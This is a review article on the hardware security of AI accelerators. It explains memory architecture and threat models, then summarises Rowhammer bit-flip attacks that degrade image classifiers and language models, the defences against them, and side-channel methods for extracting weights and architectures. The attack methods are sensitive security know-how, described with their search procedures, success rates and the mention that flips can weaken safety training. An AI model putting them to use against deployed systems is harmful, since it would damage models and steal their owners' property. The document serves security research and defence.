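# Hardware security of AI accelerators: neural processing units, high-bandwidth memory and edge devices

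## How AI accelerators work and what attackers want from them

An AI accelerator is a chip, or part of a chip, that runs neural networks quickly. The computation is mostly multiplication. Each layer of the network multiplies its input by large tables of numbers, called weights, and passes the result to the next layer. Training sets the weights, which normally stay fixed afterward. The two main kinds of accelerator are graphics processing units (GPUs), which run models in workstations and servers, and neural processing units (NPUs), which are usually part of the main chip in a phone, laptop or embedded board. *ReGate* (2025) also counts Google's TPU, a data-centre chip, as an NPU. Phones and embedded boards are edge devices, which run the model where people use it and often belong to people the maker does not control.

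Hardware security concerns what an attacker can read, corrupt or take over through the chip and its memory, rather than attacks that fool the model with crafted inputs. Much of it depends on where the data is at each moment of a run.

### One inference, step by step

An inference is a single run of a trained model on some input. AMD's laptop NPUs are a convenient example because the company's Linux kernel documentation, *AMD NPU* (Santan, 2024), describes the whole process. Before anything runs, a compiler turns the model into two files. One configures the grid of small processors that do the arithmetic, and the other holds control code, a script of which data to move and when.

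The application then opens the NPU through its driver, the part of the operating system that manages the device. According to the Linux kernel documentation, programs reach accelerators through device files separate from those for graphics. The driver reserves some columns of the grid for the job, and firmware, the software on a small controller inside the NPU, creates a separate context for it. The application copies its control code into a 64 MB buffer in main memory, writes a command that points to the code, the input and the space for the output, and waits.

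The main processor has little left to do. The driver passes the command to the firmware through a mailbox, a small message queue that both can access. The firmware executes the control code, which starts the transfer engines. These use direct memory access (DMA) to copy data between main memory and the accelerator without the processor handling each byte. When the control code ends, the controller sends an interrupt, the driver wakes the application, and the result is in the output buffer.

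The data lands in the scratchpad, a small, fast memory inside the accelerator. Unlike a processor's cache, which fills automatically, a scratchpad holds only what software puts there. AMD's Strix Point NPU has 4,096 KB of shared on-chip memory. *eIQ Neutron* (Bamberg, Minnella and colleagues, 2025) describes an NPU that the chip maker NXP ships in a commercial processor. That NPU has 16 banks of 16 kB for each of its four engines, or 1 MB in all. Because these memories are so small, the compiler cuts each layer into tiles. *sNPU* (Feng, Feng and colleagues) describes the resulting cycle, in which the NPU loads a tile of weights, fetches the matching input from main memory or from the previous layer's output if that is still on the chip, multiplies, and stores the result back in main memory.

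An array of units does the multiplying. Each unit multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total, and one Neutron engine does 256 of these operations per clock cycle. In the systolic array that *Latency Prediction for LLM Inference on NPU Systems* (2026) describes, each unit keeps its weight while the inputs stream past, so one fetch from memory serves many multiplications. Neutron instead keeps the running totals in place and moves the operands. Both arrangements reduce fetching, which takes more energy than arithmetic. Bamberg and colleagues cite an estimate that sending 256 bits across one millimetre of wire in a 10-nanometre chip takes more energy than hundreds of integer multiply-and-add steps, and fetching from memory outside the chip takes even more.

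*Empowering Hybrid Attention Models on NPUs* (2026) finds the same three parts in NPUs from Huawei, Qualcomm, AMD and Intel: a matrix unit for the large multiplications, a vector unit for the operations between them, and a scalar unit for control. On a Huawei Ascend 310P, data moved between on-chip buffers at 205 GB/s but arrived from main memory at only 95 GB/s. *T-MAN* (2025) reports 40 to 60 GB/s from main memory for Qualcomm's Snapdragon NPU. GPUs schedule their work differently, switching among thousands of threads as they run, but they also load weights from a large memory into small ones. In a data centre, a TPU's transfer engine can read and write another TPU's memory over the links that join them, so an error on one chip can affect others.

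### Main memory: rows, refresh and three kinds of DRAM

Nearly all of this data lives in DRAM, the main memory of almost every computer. *ColumnKeeper* (Kakolyris, Bostancı and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Each memory cell stores a bit as charge on a tiny capacitor, and the cells form a grid of rows and columns. To read anything, the memory controller opens a whole row. This connects every cell in the row to its column's wire, and a strip of amplifiers called the row buffer senses the small voltage changes and holds the row's contents. Further reads from the open row are quick, but reading a different row in the same grid takes longer because the controller has to close the open row before it opens the next.

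The charge in a memory cell leaks until the amplifiers can't read it reliably, so the controller refreshes every row on a schedule, typically every 64 milliseconds in DDR4 and every 32 in DDR5, the usual types of memory in desktops and servers. Opening a row many times between refreshes can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows and flip bits there, an effect known as Rowhammer. An error-correcting code (ECC) stores extra bits alongside the data, which the hardware uses to repair or at least detect a small number of flipped bits. ECC uses some capacity or bandwidth, and enough flips in one place can defeat it.

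Accelerators use three kinds of DRAM, which differ more in packaging and speed than in the memory cell. LPDDR, the low-power kind, serves phones, laptops and embedded boards. GDDR chips surround the GPU on a graphics card. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacks of DRAM chips beside the accelerator in the same package. HBM is fast because its connection to the accelerator is very wide. The HBM4 standard, which the industry body JEDEC published in April 2025, gives each stack 2,048 data lines and allows up to 2 TB/s of bandwidth and 64 GB of capacity per stack.

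NVIDIA's products show the range of AI accelerators, from a small robotics module to a workstation card to the Rubin data-centre GPU. Electronic Design's *Mini SOM Brings LLMs to Robots and Drones* gives figures for the module, NVIDIA gives them for the card, and Jon Peddie Research's *Rubin Makes Inference a Rack Problem* gives them for the Rubin GPU.

| Memory | Where it is found | Example | Capacity | Peak bandwidth |
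|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPDDR5X | Edge devices | Jetson Orin Nano 2 | 8 GB | 120 GB/s |
| GDDR7 | Workstation GPUs | RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell | 96 GB | 1,792 GB/s |
| HBM4 | Data-centre accelerators | Rubin | 288 GB | up to 22,000 GB/s |

An accelerator's security depends partly on what else uses its memory. A graphics card or data-centre accelerator has its own memory, but most edge NPUs have only a scratchpad of their own and share one pool of LPDDR with the main processor, the camera's image processor and everything else on the chip. The model's weights are therefore stored in the same memory as the operating system and the user's photographs.

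### Why the weights keep crossing the bus

A language model with 8 billion weights stored at 4 bits each takes up 4 GB, about a thousand times the capacity of the Strix Point scratchpad. The model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token requires a pass through all the layers. A layer's weights can't stay on the chip until the next pass because the following layers' weights replace them, so all 4 GB cross the memory bus for every token. At 100 GB/s, the bus can carry the model 25 times a second, which limits output to about 25 tokens a second however fast the multipliers are.

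Real devices come fairly close to the cap. NVIDIA measured Llama 3.1 8B, a model of this size at 4 bits per weight, on its Jetson Orin Nano board before and after a software update that raised the clock speeds. The board produced 14 tokens a second with 68 GB/s of bandwidth, where the cap is 17, and 19.14 with 102 GB/s, where the cap is about 25. Some shortfall is expected because the calculation leaves out other memory traffic, such as the key-value cache, which stores data about the conversation so far. The calculation also assumes one user. A server that answers many people at once can use each weight for all of them while it is on the chip, so its total output can go well above this cap.

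The example shows how exposed a model's weights are. A model running at 25 tokens a second sends all its weights over the bus every 40 milliseconds, and between passes they stay in memory outside the accelerator. An attacker who can read that memory, or the wires leading to it, doesn't need to break into the chip. Keeping the whole model on the chip would remove this exposure, but Bamberg and colleagues consider that impractical for large modern models.

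The other is the overhead of protection. Encrypting the memory hides its contents, but an attacker could still alter them, so designs usually add a check value to each block of data. *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (2026) notes that earlier designs mainly try to reduce the extra memory traffic from this security data. That traffic shares a bus with the weights. If it added 10 per cent, the cap in the example would fall from 25 tokens a second to just under 23, even if encryption took no time.

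### Keeping the transfer engine within bounds

A processor's memory management unit stops one program from reading another's data. On a chip where the processor and accelerator share memory, that unit does not control the accelerator's access. *Tessera* (Naskar, 2026) explains that the NPU's transfer engine issues its own reads to the same physical memory, and these reads do not pass through the processor's protections.

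The IOMMU fills this gap. It sits between a device and main memory and uses tables, much like the processor's, to translate each address the device uses into a physical location. If the tables have no entry for an address, the request fails. On Arm chips, which most phones use, it is called the SMMU. AMD's NPU also attaches an identifier to each partition of its grid, so that two jobs running at the same time can each reach only their own buffers. *FlexServe* (2026), a design for phones, gives control of the tables to a small trusted monitor instead of the operating system and restricts the NPU to protected pages while it does protected work.

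This check also slows real applications, by up to 15 to 20 per cent according to Feng and colleagues, because the hardware has to look up addresses for a stream of small packets (of 64 bytes, for instance), and each missing entry requires another memory access. Some NPUs have no IOMMU and instead use their own memory management unit or rely on the main processor's checks. Wherever the address tables are, they are only as trustworthy as the software that writes them. An IOMMU can't protect against a hostile operating system that controls it, or against someone with a probe on the memory wires.

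### What is at stake

Attackers have five possible targets on such a machine. One is the weights, since a copy gives a competitor the trained model without the data, computing time and expertise that went into it. Another is user data. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of health records passing through a medical model. For language models, *Secure eFPGA-Enabled Edge LLM Inference* (2026) points to the KV cache, the stored conversation data mentioned above. The cache contains the user's prompts in processed form and sits in the same memory as the weights.

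An attacker may also want wrong answers. Lee and colleagues cite work in which small changes to a model's weights drastically altered its predictions, and errors in the arithmetic can do damage too. Availability matters most where a late answer is as bad as a wrong one, as in a self-driving car. The last target is the host machine. An accelerator reads and writes main memory, and its driver usually runs with the operating system's full privileges, so a flaw in either may give an attacker access to far more than the model. On phones, as Feng and colleagues note, the NPU can typically reach the secure memory that holds data such as the owner's facial features, so an attacker who hijacks the NPU can use it to bypass the processor's defences.

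### Three attackers

The least privileged attacker is a program that shares the chip, either as an ordinary application or as another customer's job on a cloud machine. It uses the accelerator through the same driver as every other program. Accelerators are routinely shared. Strix Point supports 16 jobs at once, and Feng and colleagues describe cars in which the network that maps the space around the vehicle may run alongside the entertainment system. The attacker has to find something that the hardware or driver fails to separate, perhaps data left in a scratchpad or a memory row next to another program's.

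The operator, or any software with the operator's privileges, starts with much more access. This attacker may be a cloud company's administrator, an intruder who has taken over the operating system, or the owner of a device with someone else's model on it. Lee and colleagues observe that an attacker with full control of the host can potentially reach the data the host sends to the accelerator without attacking the accelerator itself. Naskar tested this on an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Xavier board and, with administrator rights and no exploit, recovered the weights of three small models byte for byte from shared memory.

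An attacker holding the device can mount attacks that software cannot. Lee and colleagues list the main ones: tapping the bus between chip and memory, moving a memory chip to another machine before its data fades, measuring power use or radio emission, and disturbing the supply voltage until the chip miscalculates. Opportunities for these attacks are growing as models move into devices people can pick up. Electronic Design reports that the delivery company Wing flies Jetson modules across its drone fleet and that Matic is putting them in home-cleaning robots. HBM is harder to tap because its connections run inside the package, so some GPU security designs treat it as trusted, like the chip itself. That reasoning holds against a probe, but the packaging doesn't protect the memory from an operator who can have the GPU read it out.

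Someone who plants a malicious circuit during design or manufacture fits none of these descriptions, and can in principle threaten all five targets.

Published defences rarely address all of these attackers at once, so two accelerators described as "secure" can protect against entirely different ones. *Efficient Scheduling Exploration for Secure DNN Accelerators* (2026) makes a common set of assumptions. It treats the chip as trusted and everything outside it as untrusted, and it excludes attacks through power use and radio emissions. Feng and colleagues defend against other programs and a hostile driver but exclude physical attacks. Naskar considers a hostile operating system and a probe on the memory bus but excludes voltage glitches.

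## From 2014: flipped memory bits and neural networks

Operating systems stop one program from writing to another's memory. In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed that a program can use Rowhammer to get around this protection without exploiting any software flaw. Neural networks later proved unusually vulnerable to such attacks. A model that keeps working despite thousands of random errors can fail completely when an attacker flips a few chosen bits, or even just one.

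### How Rowhammer flips a bit

A DRAM chip opens a row by raising the voltage on a wire that runs along it. Each time that voltage rises and falls, cells in the neighbouring rows lose slightly more charge than through ordinary leakage. A few openings do no harm, because the next refresh restores the charge. But if a program opens the same row often enough between two refreshes, a weak cell in a neighbouring row may lose so much charge that the amplifiers misread it. The refresh then writes the wrong value back at full strength, and nothing reports an error.

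Kim's team tested 129 memory modules from three manufacturers. According to its retrospective, *RowHammer* (2019), 110 of them produced errors, including every module made in 2012 and 2013. An earlier summary, *RowHammer* (2016), reports that as few as 139,000 row openings caused a flip. A row takes roughly 50 nanoseconds to open and close, so more than a million openings fit into a 64-millisecond refresh period, well above that minimum. The same summary reports that over 70 per cent of the faulty cells failed in all ten rounds of testing. This regularity makes the fault useful to an attacker, who can find the weak cells in advance and then try to get the victim's data placed on them.

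The number of openings needed to flip a bit has fallen considerably. *Probabilistic Tracker Management Policies for Low-Cost and Scalable Rowhammer Mitigation* (2024) gives 10,000 for DDR4 and 4,800 for LPDDR4, both as of 2020. Part of the drop comes from wider testing, since the same table includes a later DDR3 measurement of 22,400. But *Revisiting RowHammer* (2020) found that newer chips from a given manufacturer were more vulnerable than older ones. These figures are for the weakest rows, and most rows withstand more openings. In one module described in *Enabling Efficient and Scalable DRAM Read Disturbance Mitigation* (2024), the first flip took between 12,000 and 96,000 openings, depending on the row.

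Memory makers responded with target row refresh (TRR), in which circuitry inside the chip looks for rows that the controller opens unusually often and gives their neighbours an extra refresh. A bank of memory can have 32,768 rows, and a separate counter for each would be expensive, so the chip tracks only a few at a time. An attacker can exploit this limit by opening decoy rows. Suppose the tracker has four slots and a program opens twelve rows heavily. At least eight go unrecorded, and their neighbours get no extra refresh. The attacker only has to make sure the rows beside the victim's data are among the unrecorded ones.

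Real trackers choose rows by rules that manufacturers don't publish, so attackers search for patterns that work. *ROBBIN* (2026) describes how Blacksmith, an automated search tool, tries many combinations of rows and timings until some get past TRR. JEDEC has since added per-row activation counting to the DDR5 specification, which removes the shortage of slots but only helps people who buy new memory. Error-correcting codes stop only some flips. Researchers have since measured Rowhammer in HBM and used it against a graphics card in the 2025 GPUHammer attack.

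### Why a few bits matter so much

A neural network adds up thousands of products at every step, so a small error in one weight usually has little effect on the sum. Yao, Rakin and Fan (2020), in *DeepHammer*, flipped 100 random bits in ResNet-20, a small image classifier, and its accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Deliberately chosen flips do far more damage, partly because some bits in a number are worth much more than others.

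A 16-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, five exponent bits and ten fraction bits. In this format, the weight 0.02 is about 1.28 × 2⁻⁶. The exponent field contains the exponent plus 15, which here is 9, or 01001 in binary. Flipping the top bit of that field from 0 to 1 gives 11001, or 25, and the weight becomes about 1.28 × 2¹⁰, or 1,311, which is 65,536 times its original value. Flipping the last fraction bit instead would change the weight by about 0.000015.

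Many language models use another 16-bit format, bfloat16, which has eight exponent bits. Flipping the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies a weight by 2¹²⁸. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) accordingly finds bfloat16 more fragile than the ordinary 16-bit format.

Integers are safer. Quantisation replaces each weight with a small integer and a scale factor that many weights share. In the usual 8-bit encoding, the top bit counts as −128 and the others as 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1:

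q = −128·b₇ + 64·b₆ + 32·b₅ + … + b₀

The integer 5 is 00000101. Flipping its top bit gives 10000101, which is −128 + 5 = −123. With a scale of 0.004, the weight goes from 0.02 to −0.492. The error is large but bounded. Engineers commonly set the scale so that the largest weight in the group becomes 127, and a flip can then change a weight by only slightly more than that largest weight.

The damage from a flipped bit also depends on the weight's place in the network. An attacker with a copy of the model can estimate this effect using the gradient, which training uses to reduce the model's error. The gradient estimates how much the error would change if each weight moved slightly, so the attacker can use it to find the flips that increase the error most.

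### From single flips to a working attack

Hong, Frigo and colleagues made the first systematic study of the problem in *Terminal Brain Damage* (2019). They tested 19 image classifiers that stored their weights as 32-bit floating-point numbers. For the eight smallest, they flipped every bit of every weight, one at a time, and measured the accuracy after each flip. Doing the same for a large network would have taken about 942 days, so for the other 11 they sampled weights and test images and tested only exponent bits.

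In most of the models, between 40 and 50 per cent of the weights had at least one bit whose flip cut accuracy by more than a tenth of its original value. Every model had at least one weight where a single flip cut accuracy by over 90 per cent. In the models tested with flips in both directions, only flips from 0 to 1 did this kind of damage. Trained weights are mostly smaller than 1, so their top exponent bit is normally 0, and changing it to 1 makes the weight enormous.

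Hong and colleagues then simulated Rowhammer using measured flips from 12 memory set-ups. Their stronger attacker, who knew the weights and could target a particular one, had to hammer a median of 64 rows to find a usable weak cell. The weaker attacker knew nothing about the model and couldn't choose where the flips landed, but damaged a large classifier in an average of 15.6 of 25 runs. Success depended heavily on the memory, ranging from 24 of 25 runs on the most vulnerable set-up to one on the set-up with the fewest usable flips. Stray flips caused only six crashes in 300 runs, so they rarely gave the attack away.

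The team also converted one small network to 8-bit integers, which reduced the share of vulnerable weights from 49 per cent to zero. This seemed to be an easy fix, but the team tested only one flip at a time, and an attacker may be able to make several.

In the same year, *Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) showed how to choose several flips that do severe damage together. The method, progressive bit search, ranks the bits in each layer by gradient, tries the leading candidates, keeps the flip that raises the error most, and repeats the search on the damaged network. Thirteen flips among 93 million bits reduced the accuracy of an 8-bit ResNet-18 classifier from 69.8 per cent to 0.1 per cent on a test with 1,000 categories. A hundred random flips lowered it by less than one percentage point. The attacker needed the network's design, all its weights and a small batch of test data, but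 not the training data. Rakin and colleagues also assumed that the attacker could flip any bit, which real memory does not allow.

Yao and colleagues removed that assumption. They first mapped the weak cells in a desktop computer's DDR3 memory, then restricted the search to bits that could be flipped in those cells. Their attacker ran an ordinary program on the same machine as the model, knew its weights and could read the weight file. Across 12 classifiers, it took between 2 and 24 flips to reduce accuracy to roughly the level of guessing, with the minimum of two for MobileNet-V2, a compact network for phones.

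Preparation took about five hours for each memory bank, but the attack itself took less than ten minutes. The attack had to be precise, because extra flips outside the chosen set reduced the damage. The memory was also very poor, with about 600,000 weak bits. When Yao and colleagues retested four networks with only one in a thousand of those weak bits, two withstood the attack.

### Language models: size and quantisation

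Language models have hundreds or thousands of times more weights than these classifiers, and early evidence was mixed on whether this redundancy protects them. One team flipped 500 sign bits in a model with 1.8 billion weights, and the model still had 94 per cent accuracy on a simple task. *BitFlipScope* (2025) recounts that another attack, GenBFA, cut the accuracy of an 8-bit Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights from 67.3 per cent to zero with three flips.

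Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025), in *SBFA*, reduced the number of flips needed to one. Their search multiplies each weight's gradient by the largest change that a flip could make while keeping the weight within its layer's normal range. The range limit avoids extreme values that would crash the program or show up in a simple inspection. The search then tries the 100 most promising bits. It took 12 minutes on the smallest model in the table and 18 on the largest. The table's scores are for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns 25 per cent, and its 16-bit format is bfloat16.

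| Model (billions of weights) | 16-bit accuracy before and after one flip | Bits that each broke the 16-bit model, of 100 tried | Accuracy before and after flips in 8-bit weights only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (1.7) | 53% → 0% | 53 | 48% → 0%, one flip |
| Qwen3 (4) | 69% → 0% | 15 | 71% → 0%, one flip |
| Qwen3 (8) | 70% → 0% | 38 | 67% → 5%, one flip |
| Gemma 3 (12) | 72% → 0% | 22 | 64% → 4%, five flips |
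| Qwen3 (14) | 77% → 0% | 40 | 79% → 8%, one flip |

Larger models were not visibly better protected. Quantisation gives some protection, since only two of the candidates were fatal on their own in the 8-bit Qwen3 models. But an attacker needs only one, and 8-bit models usually keep a few small tables of numbers in 16 bits. When Guo and colleagues also allowed flips in those tables, a single flip was fatal to Gemma 3 too. These are the best results from three runs, scored on 100 questions, and the flips were made in software. They show that fatal bits exist and are quick to find, but not that an attacker can flip them in a given machine's memory.

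Harmful bits are also easier to find in some models than in others. In *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) flipped 64 bits chosen by each of five search methods, one at a time, in three 8-bit models. With the most destructive method, 62 of the 64 flips each removed at least half of Mistral-7B's accuracy. The same method found no harmful bits in Gemma-2-2B, the smallest of the three models, although another method found three.

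For Llama-2-7B the figure was only one in 64, which understates the damage. The model's accuracy started at 47 per cent, so even a fall to pure guessing would have removed less than half its score. Its ability to predict ordinary text collapsed after 61 of the 64 flips. Wang and colleagues then flipped the same bits, without searching again, in models that combine Llama-2 with an image reader, and all 64 flips removed at least half the accuracy. Someone who studies a popular open model may therefore be able to damage products built on it.

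*SilentStriker* (2025) looked for flips that make a model's answers wrong but keep its prose fluent, so that the failure is less obvious. An 8-billion-weight Llama model lost much of its accuracy on mathematics problems after about 20 flips in 8-bit form and about 40 in a 4-bit floating-point format. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (2026) targets availability, using flips that make a model generate output endlessly. Coalson and colleagues found that chosen flips can also weaken a model's safety training, a result that *TFL* (2026) reviews.

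### An attack that does not need the weights

Nearly all of these attacks require knowing the weights, which is easy for an open model and hard for a private one. Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, removed this requirement by targeting the numbers that quantisation leaves at higher precision. Quantised classifiers typically keep their biases, constants added to each layer's output, as 32-bit integers. Quantised language models keep their normalisation weights, which rescale the signal between layers, in floating point. One random flip among these numbers lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, compared with no loss from a random flip among its 8-bit weights.

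The attack, CoarseHammer, can use a flip anywhere in these small tables, which makes a usable flip much easier to produce. Suppose one bit in 100 million is weak, and the attacker has mapped 1 GiB of memory, or 262,144 pages. The chance that some page has a weak cell at one exact position is about 262,144 ÷ 100,000,000, or 0.26 per cent. For 28 exact positions on separate pages, it is practically zero. If any bit in the target tables works, the chance of at least one flip exceeds 94 per cent for all six classifiers in the study. In simulations with weak bits this rare, CoarseHammer broke the models in up to 84 per cent of runs, while the progressive bit search and DeepHammer never did.

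Abumandour and colleagues also ran the attack on a real server whose DDR4 memory had TRR. The attacker had no special privileges and knew the model's structure but not its weights. The attack took about half a minute and brought median accuracy to within 2.2 points of guessing for all ten models, including four language models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion weights. It flipped about 125 to 130 bits in each language model, more than the simulations suggest. The attack works only if the target numbers are in DRAM that the attacker can hammer, so it can't affect an accelerator that keeps them in on-chip memory.

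### Defences built into the model

Using fewer bits per weight is an attractive defence because it also saves memory, and it works well against accidental errors. In *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026), floating-point networks collapsed when about one bit in 100,000 was wrong, while networks with 1-bit weights remained usable with up to one in 1,000 wrong. Using fewer bits also slows a gradient search. Abumandour and colleagues cite a ResNet-20 for which 1-bit weights raised the number of flips needed from 28 to 541. But turning the biases and normalisation weights into single bits would badly hurt accuracy, so designers leave them as they are, and an attacker who knows this targets them directly. CoarseHammer succeeded in 96 per cent of simulated runs against both 6-bit and 4-bit versions of a Llama model.

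Clipping caps the signals that pass between layers, so that one huge weight can't dominate the layers after it. Hong and colleagues tried a fixed cap on AlexNet, an older classifier. The share of vulnerable weights fell from 47 to 3 per cent, but accuracy dropped from 57 to 40 per cent. Caps fitted to each layer's normal range preserved accuracy and left about 5 per cent of the weights vulnerable. Against CoarseHammer, fitted caps made no difference. Integer arithmetic already limits signals to almost the same range, and a corrupted bias can do damage by holding a signal at the limit for every input. Much stricter caps cut the attack's success rate from 90 to 67 per cent on one network but barely helped the other five.

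Checksums try to detect the change instead of limiting it. The flip happens in memory after the model file is loaded, so verifying the file beforehand cannot catch it, and the software has to keep checking as the model runs. A 4-byte checksum for every 512 one-byte weights adds only 0.8 per cent to their storage. To save time, however, several schemes check only the bits or layers that a gradient search would select, which leaves gaps in coverage. Abumandour and colleagues point out that CoarseHammer uses none of those bits, and that most published defences leave the biases unprotected.

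Protecting a small set of bits does little, even against gradient searches. Yao and colleagues ran their search, marked the bits it found as unflippable, and repeated this ten times without much weakening the attack. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) suggests how many weights need protection. With up to ten flips, the progressive bit search lowered the accuracy of an undefended ResNet-18 by an average of 89 points. Protecting the 100 most sensitive weights reduced the drop to 59 points, and protecting 100,000, about 1 per cent of the network, reduced it to zero.

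Error-correcting codes over the weights can repair damage as well as detect it, and some designers have tested them against attackers who know the design. *LEAN* (2026) groups 1,023 sign bits from scattered weights into a block that can correct 19 errors, so an attacker has to flip 20 bits in the same block to defeat the correction. For a model with about 3.6 bits per weight, the code takes up about 5 per cent of the storage. The whole scheme, which also shrinks the range of the weights, lowers accuracy on a standard image test by about five points.

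*SANAI* (2026) embeds its check bits in the weights themselves and arranges them with a secret key. Attackers who knew the code and its layout caused no lasting damage, because the scheme restored every weight exactly. An attacker who obtained the key could overwhelm it again, though with less effect. The choice of weights to protect was also critical. When the designers protected the largest weights instead of the most influential ones, the model collapsed as if it had no defence. Both codes concentrate on sign flips in the weights, so a system that uses either one still needs separate protection for its biases and normalisation weights.

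Retraining helps against an attacker who chose which bits to flip from an older copy of the model, because those choices go out of date as the weights change. CoarseHammer's targets stay the same during retraining. Abumandour and colleagues kept training six classifiers for 50 rounds while flipping up to four bits per round. Four fell to chance-level accuracy in every run. The other two recovered some accuracy between flips, but still dropped from around 95 per cent to 16 and 25 per cent on average.

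Aegis, a more elaborate defence, trains extra classifiers at intermediate layers and answers each query from a randomly chosen one. Against Aegis, the progressive bit search needed up to 38 times as many flips. CoarseHammer's median rose only from four flips to six, because its targets lie so early in the network that nearly all the extra classifiers depend on them. Training those classifiers on CoarseHammer's flips raised the median only to ten.

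Another approach, described by Yan, Qiu and Zhang (2025) in *ObfusBFA*, is to insert random dummy operations so that a carefully aimed flip hits an arbitrary location instead. They report that this adds little time or storage, and they also tested it against attackers who could flip more bits. The method relies on random flips being harmless, which is usually but not always true. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) flipped three in every 10,000 weight bits of a small language model at random in each of 500 runs. Most runs did little harm, but 26 wrecked the model.

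Preventing the flips would protect every part of a model. Abumandour and colleagues point to Citadel, which keeps different programs' data physically apart in DRAM so that one program cannot hammer another's rows. Citadel uses 7.2 per cent more memory on average and would stop their attack whatever numbers the model stores in memory.

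## From 2018: recovering models from power, radio emission and memory traffic

Many bit-flip attacks require a copy of the weights, which the maker of a private model tries to keep secret. From 2018, researchers showed that an attacker can work out much of that secret by measuring the hardware. A chip's power use, radio emission, timing and memory traffic all vary with what it computes. These are called side channels, and using them doesn't require a software flaw. Cryptographers had used side channels since the 1990s to extract keys from smartcards.

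The attacker may want the model's architecture (the number, type and size of its layers), its weights, or the data that a user feeds in. The architecture is usually the easiest to get. *SoK*, a survey of physical attacks by Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024), found that every method for extracting weights either recovered the architecture first or assumed the attacker knew it. An attacker who has only the architecture can still train new weights for it, which produces an approximate copy of the model. Potluri and Koushanfar's survey, also titled *SoK*, distinguishes such copies from exact ones.

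User inputs are harder to rank. They change with every run, so the attacker may get only one measurement of each. But a blurry outline of a medical image may be enough, and Horváth and colleagues recovered some attributes of inputs without knowing anything about the network.

Four experiments on real hardware cover most of this range. *CSI Neural Network* (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, 2018) attacked microcontrollers, the simple processors in small appliances. *Hermes Attack* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) recorded the traffic between a computer and its graphics card. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) extracted weights from NVIDIA's Jetson boards, and *TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) recovered architectures from Google's Edge TPU.

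| Study | Target | Main equipment | What the attack recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batina and colleagues | ATmega328P and ARM Cortex-M3 microcontrollers | Radio probe and oscilloscope | Architecture, weights and inputs of small networks |
| Zhu and colleagues | Three NVIDIA GeForce cards | Bus analyser | Complete models with unchanged accuracy |
| Horvath and colleagues | Jetson Nano and Jetson Orin Nano | Radio probe and oscilloscope | 9,564 and 316 parameters from the first layers |
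| Kurian and colleagues | Google Edge TPU | Radio probe on a motorised table, oscilloscope, pattern-matching trigger | Layer settings, 99.91 per cent correct |

### Why power and emission follow the data

Chips store bits as voltages, and changing a voltage takes a little current. On the microcontrollers Batina and colleagues studied, the wires that carry data reset to zero before every instruction. Loading a number therefore uses power roughly in proportion to how many 1s it has in binary (its Hamming weight). When a new number overwrites an old one, the power depends instead on how many bits change. The current also produces a weak radio signal, which a probe near the chip can pick up.

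Suppose an attacker feeds known inputs to a neuron and wants its secret weight. The chip multiplies each input by that weight. For every possible weight, the attacker works out what the products would be and counts their 1s:

| Input | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of 1s if the weight is 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Number of 1s if the weight is 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

If the four power readings are low, low, high and medium, the weight is more likely to be 3. Real readings are noisy, so the attacker records many runs and calculates, for each candidate weight w, the correlation between the predicted counts and the readings t:

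r(w) = correlation between HW(xᵢ · w) and tᵢ over all runs i

The candidate with the highest correlation is the best guess. A weight of 6 would give the same counts as 3, because doubling a binary number only shifts its digits. Doubling a floating-point number changes only its exponent, so Batina and colleagues recovered the fraction, exponent and sign separately.

The method is efficient because the attacker can test one weight at a time. Two 16-bit weights have about 4.3 billion possible combinations, but guessing them separately takes only 131,072 tries. Batina and colleagues used 1,000 recordings to recover weights on the 8-bit ATmega to a precision of about 0.01. They report needing about twice as many on the 32-bit Cortex-M3, where they show one recovered weight, 2.453. Kurian and colleagues, reviewing the 2019 version, list parameter extraction on the 32-bit chip as unsuccessful.

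The rest of the network was easier to recover. The recording showed each neuron separately, and each type of activation function, the non-linear step after a neuron's sum, had its own timing pattern. The simplest, ReLU, took an average of 6 microseconds on the ATmega, while softmax took 814. Sigmoid and tanh had similar averages, but their times varied with the input in different ways.

Batina and colleagues also reversed the attack to find an unknown input to a known network. The first layer multiplies each input value by many different weights, so one run provides many measurements of that value. About 20 multiplications were enough to identify an input value reliably.

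### What memory traffic reveals

Encrypting memory hides the values being transferred, but usually not their number or addresses. Suppose a layer uses 8-bit values and has no biases. An observer sees it read 784 bytes, then 100,352 bytes that never change between runs, and then write 128 bytes. Since 784 × 128 = 100,352, this is almost certainly a fully connected layer with 784 inputs and 128 outputs. The next layer begins by reading those 128 bytes, so the order of transfers also shows how the layers connect.

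Convolutional layers, common in image networks, apply small tables of weights across the whole image, so several layer shapes can produce the same transfer sizes and the attacker needs other clues to tell them apart. According to Batina and colleagues, Hua and colleagues had earlier used memory traffic and timing to recover the structures of the image classifiers AlexNet and SqueezeNet, but they observed the traffic through a malicious circuit they had added. *Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators* (2023) describes an attack that exploits how accelerators reuse data to recover four known image networks.

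This calculation does not work on sparse models, whose makers set many weights to zero and store only the rest. If 90 per cent of the weights in the example were zero, the accelerator would read about 10,000 weights plus their positions, and the total would no longer reveal the layer's dimensions. *SparseLock* (2023) notes that the older attacks fail on such models, but that a newer one, HuffDuff, works on both sparse and compressed networks. Sparsity can also leak information through running time. Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2026), in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, describe an attack on networks that skip multiplications by zero to save time. The running time then depends on the input, and the attacker uses it to predict the network's answer.

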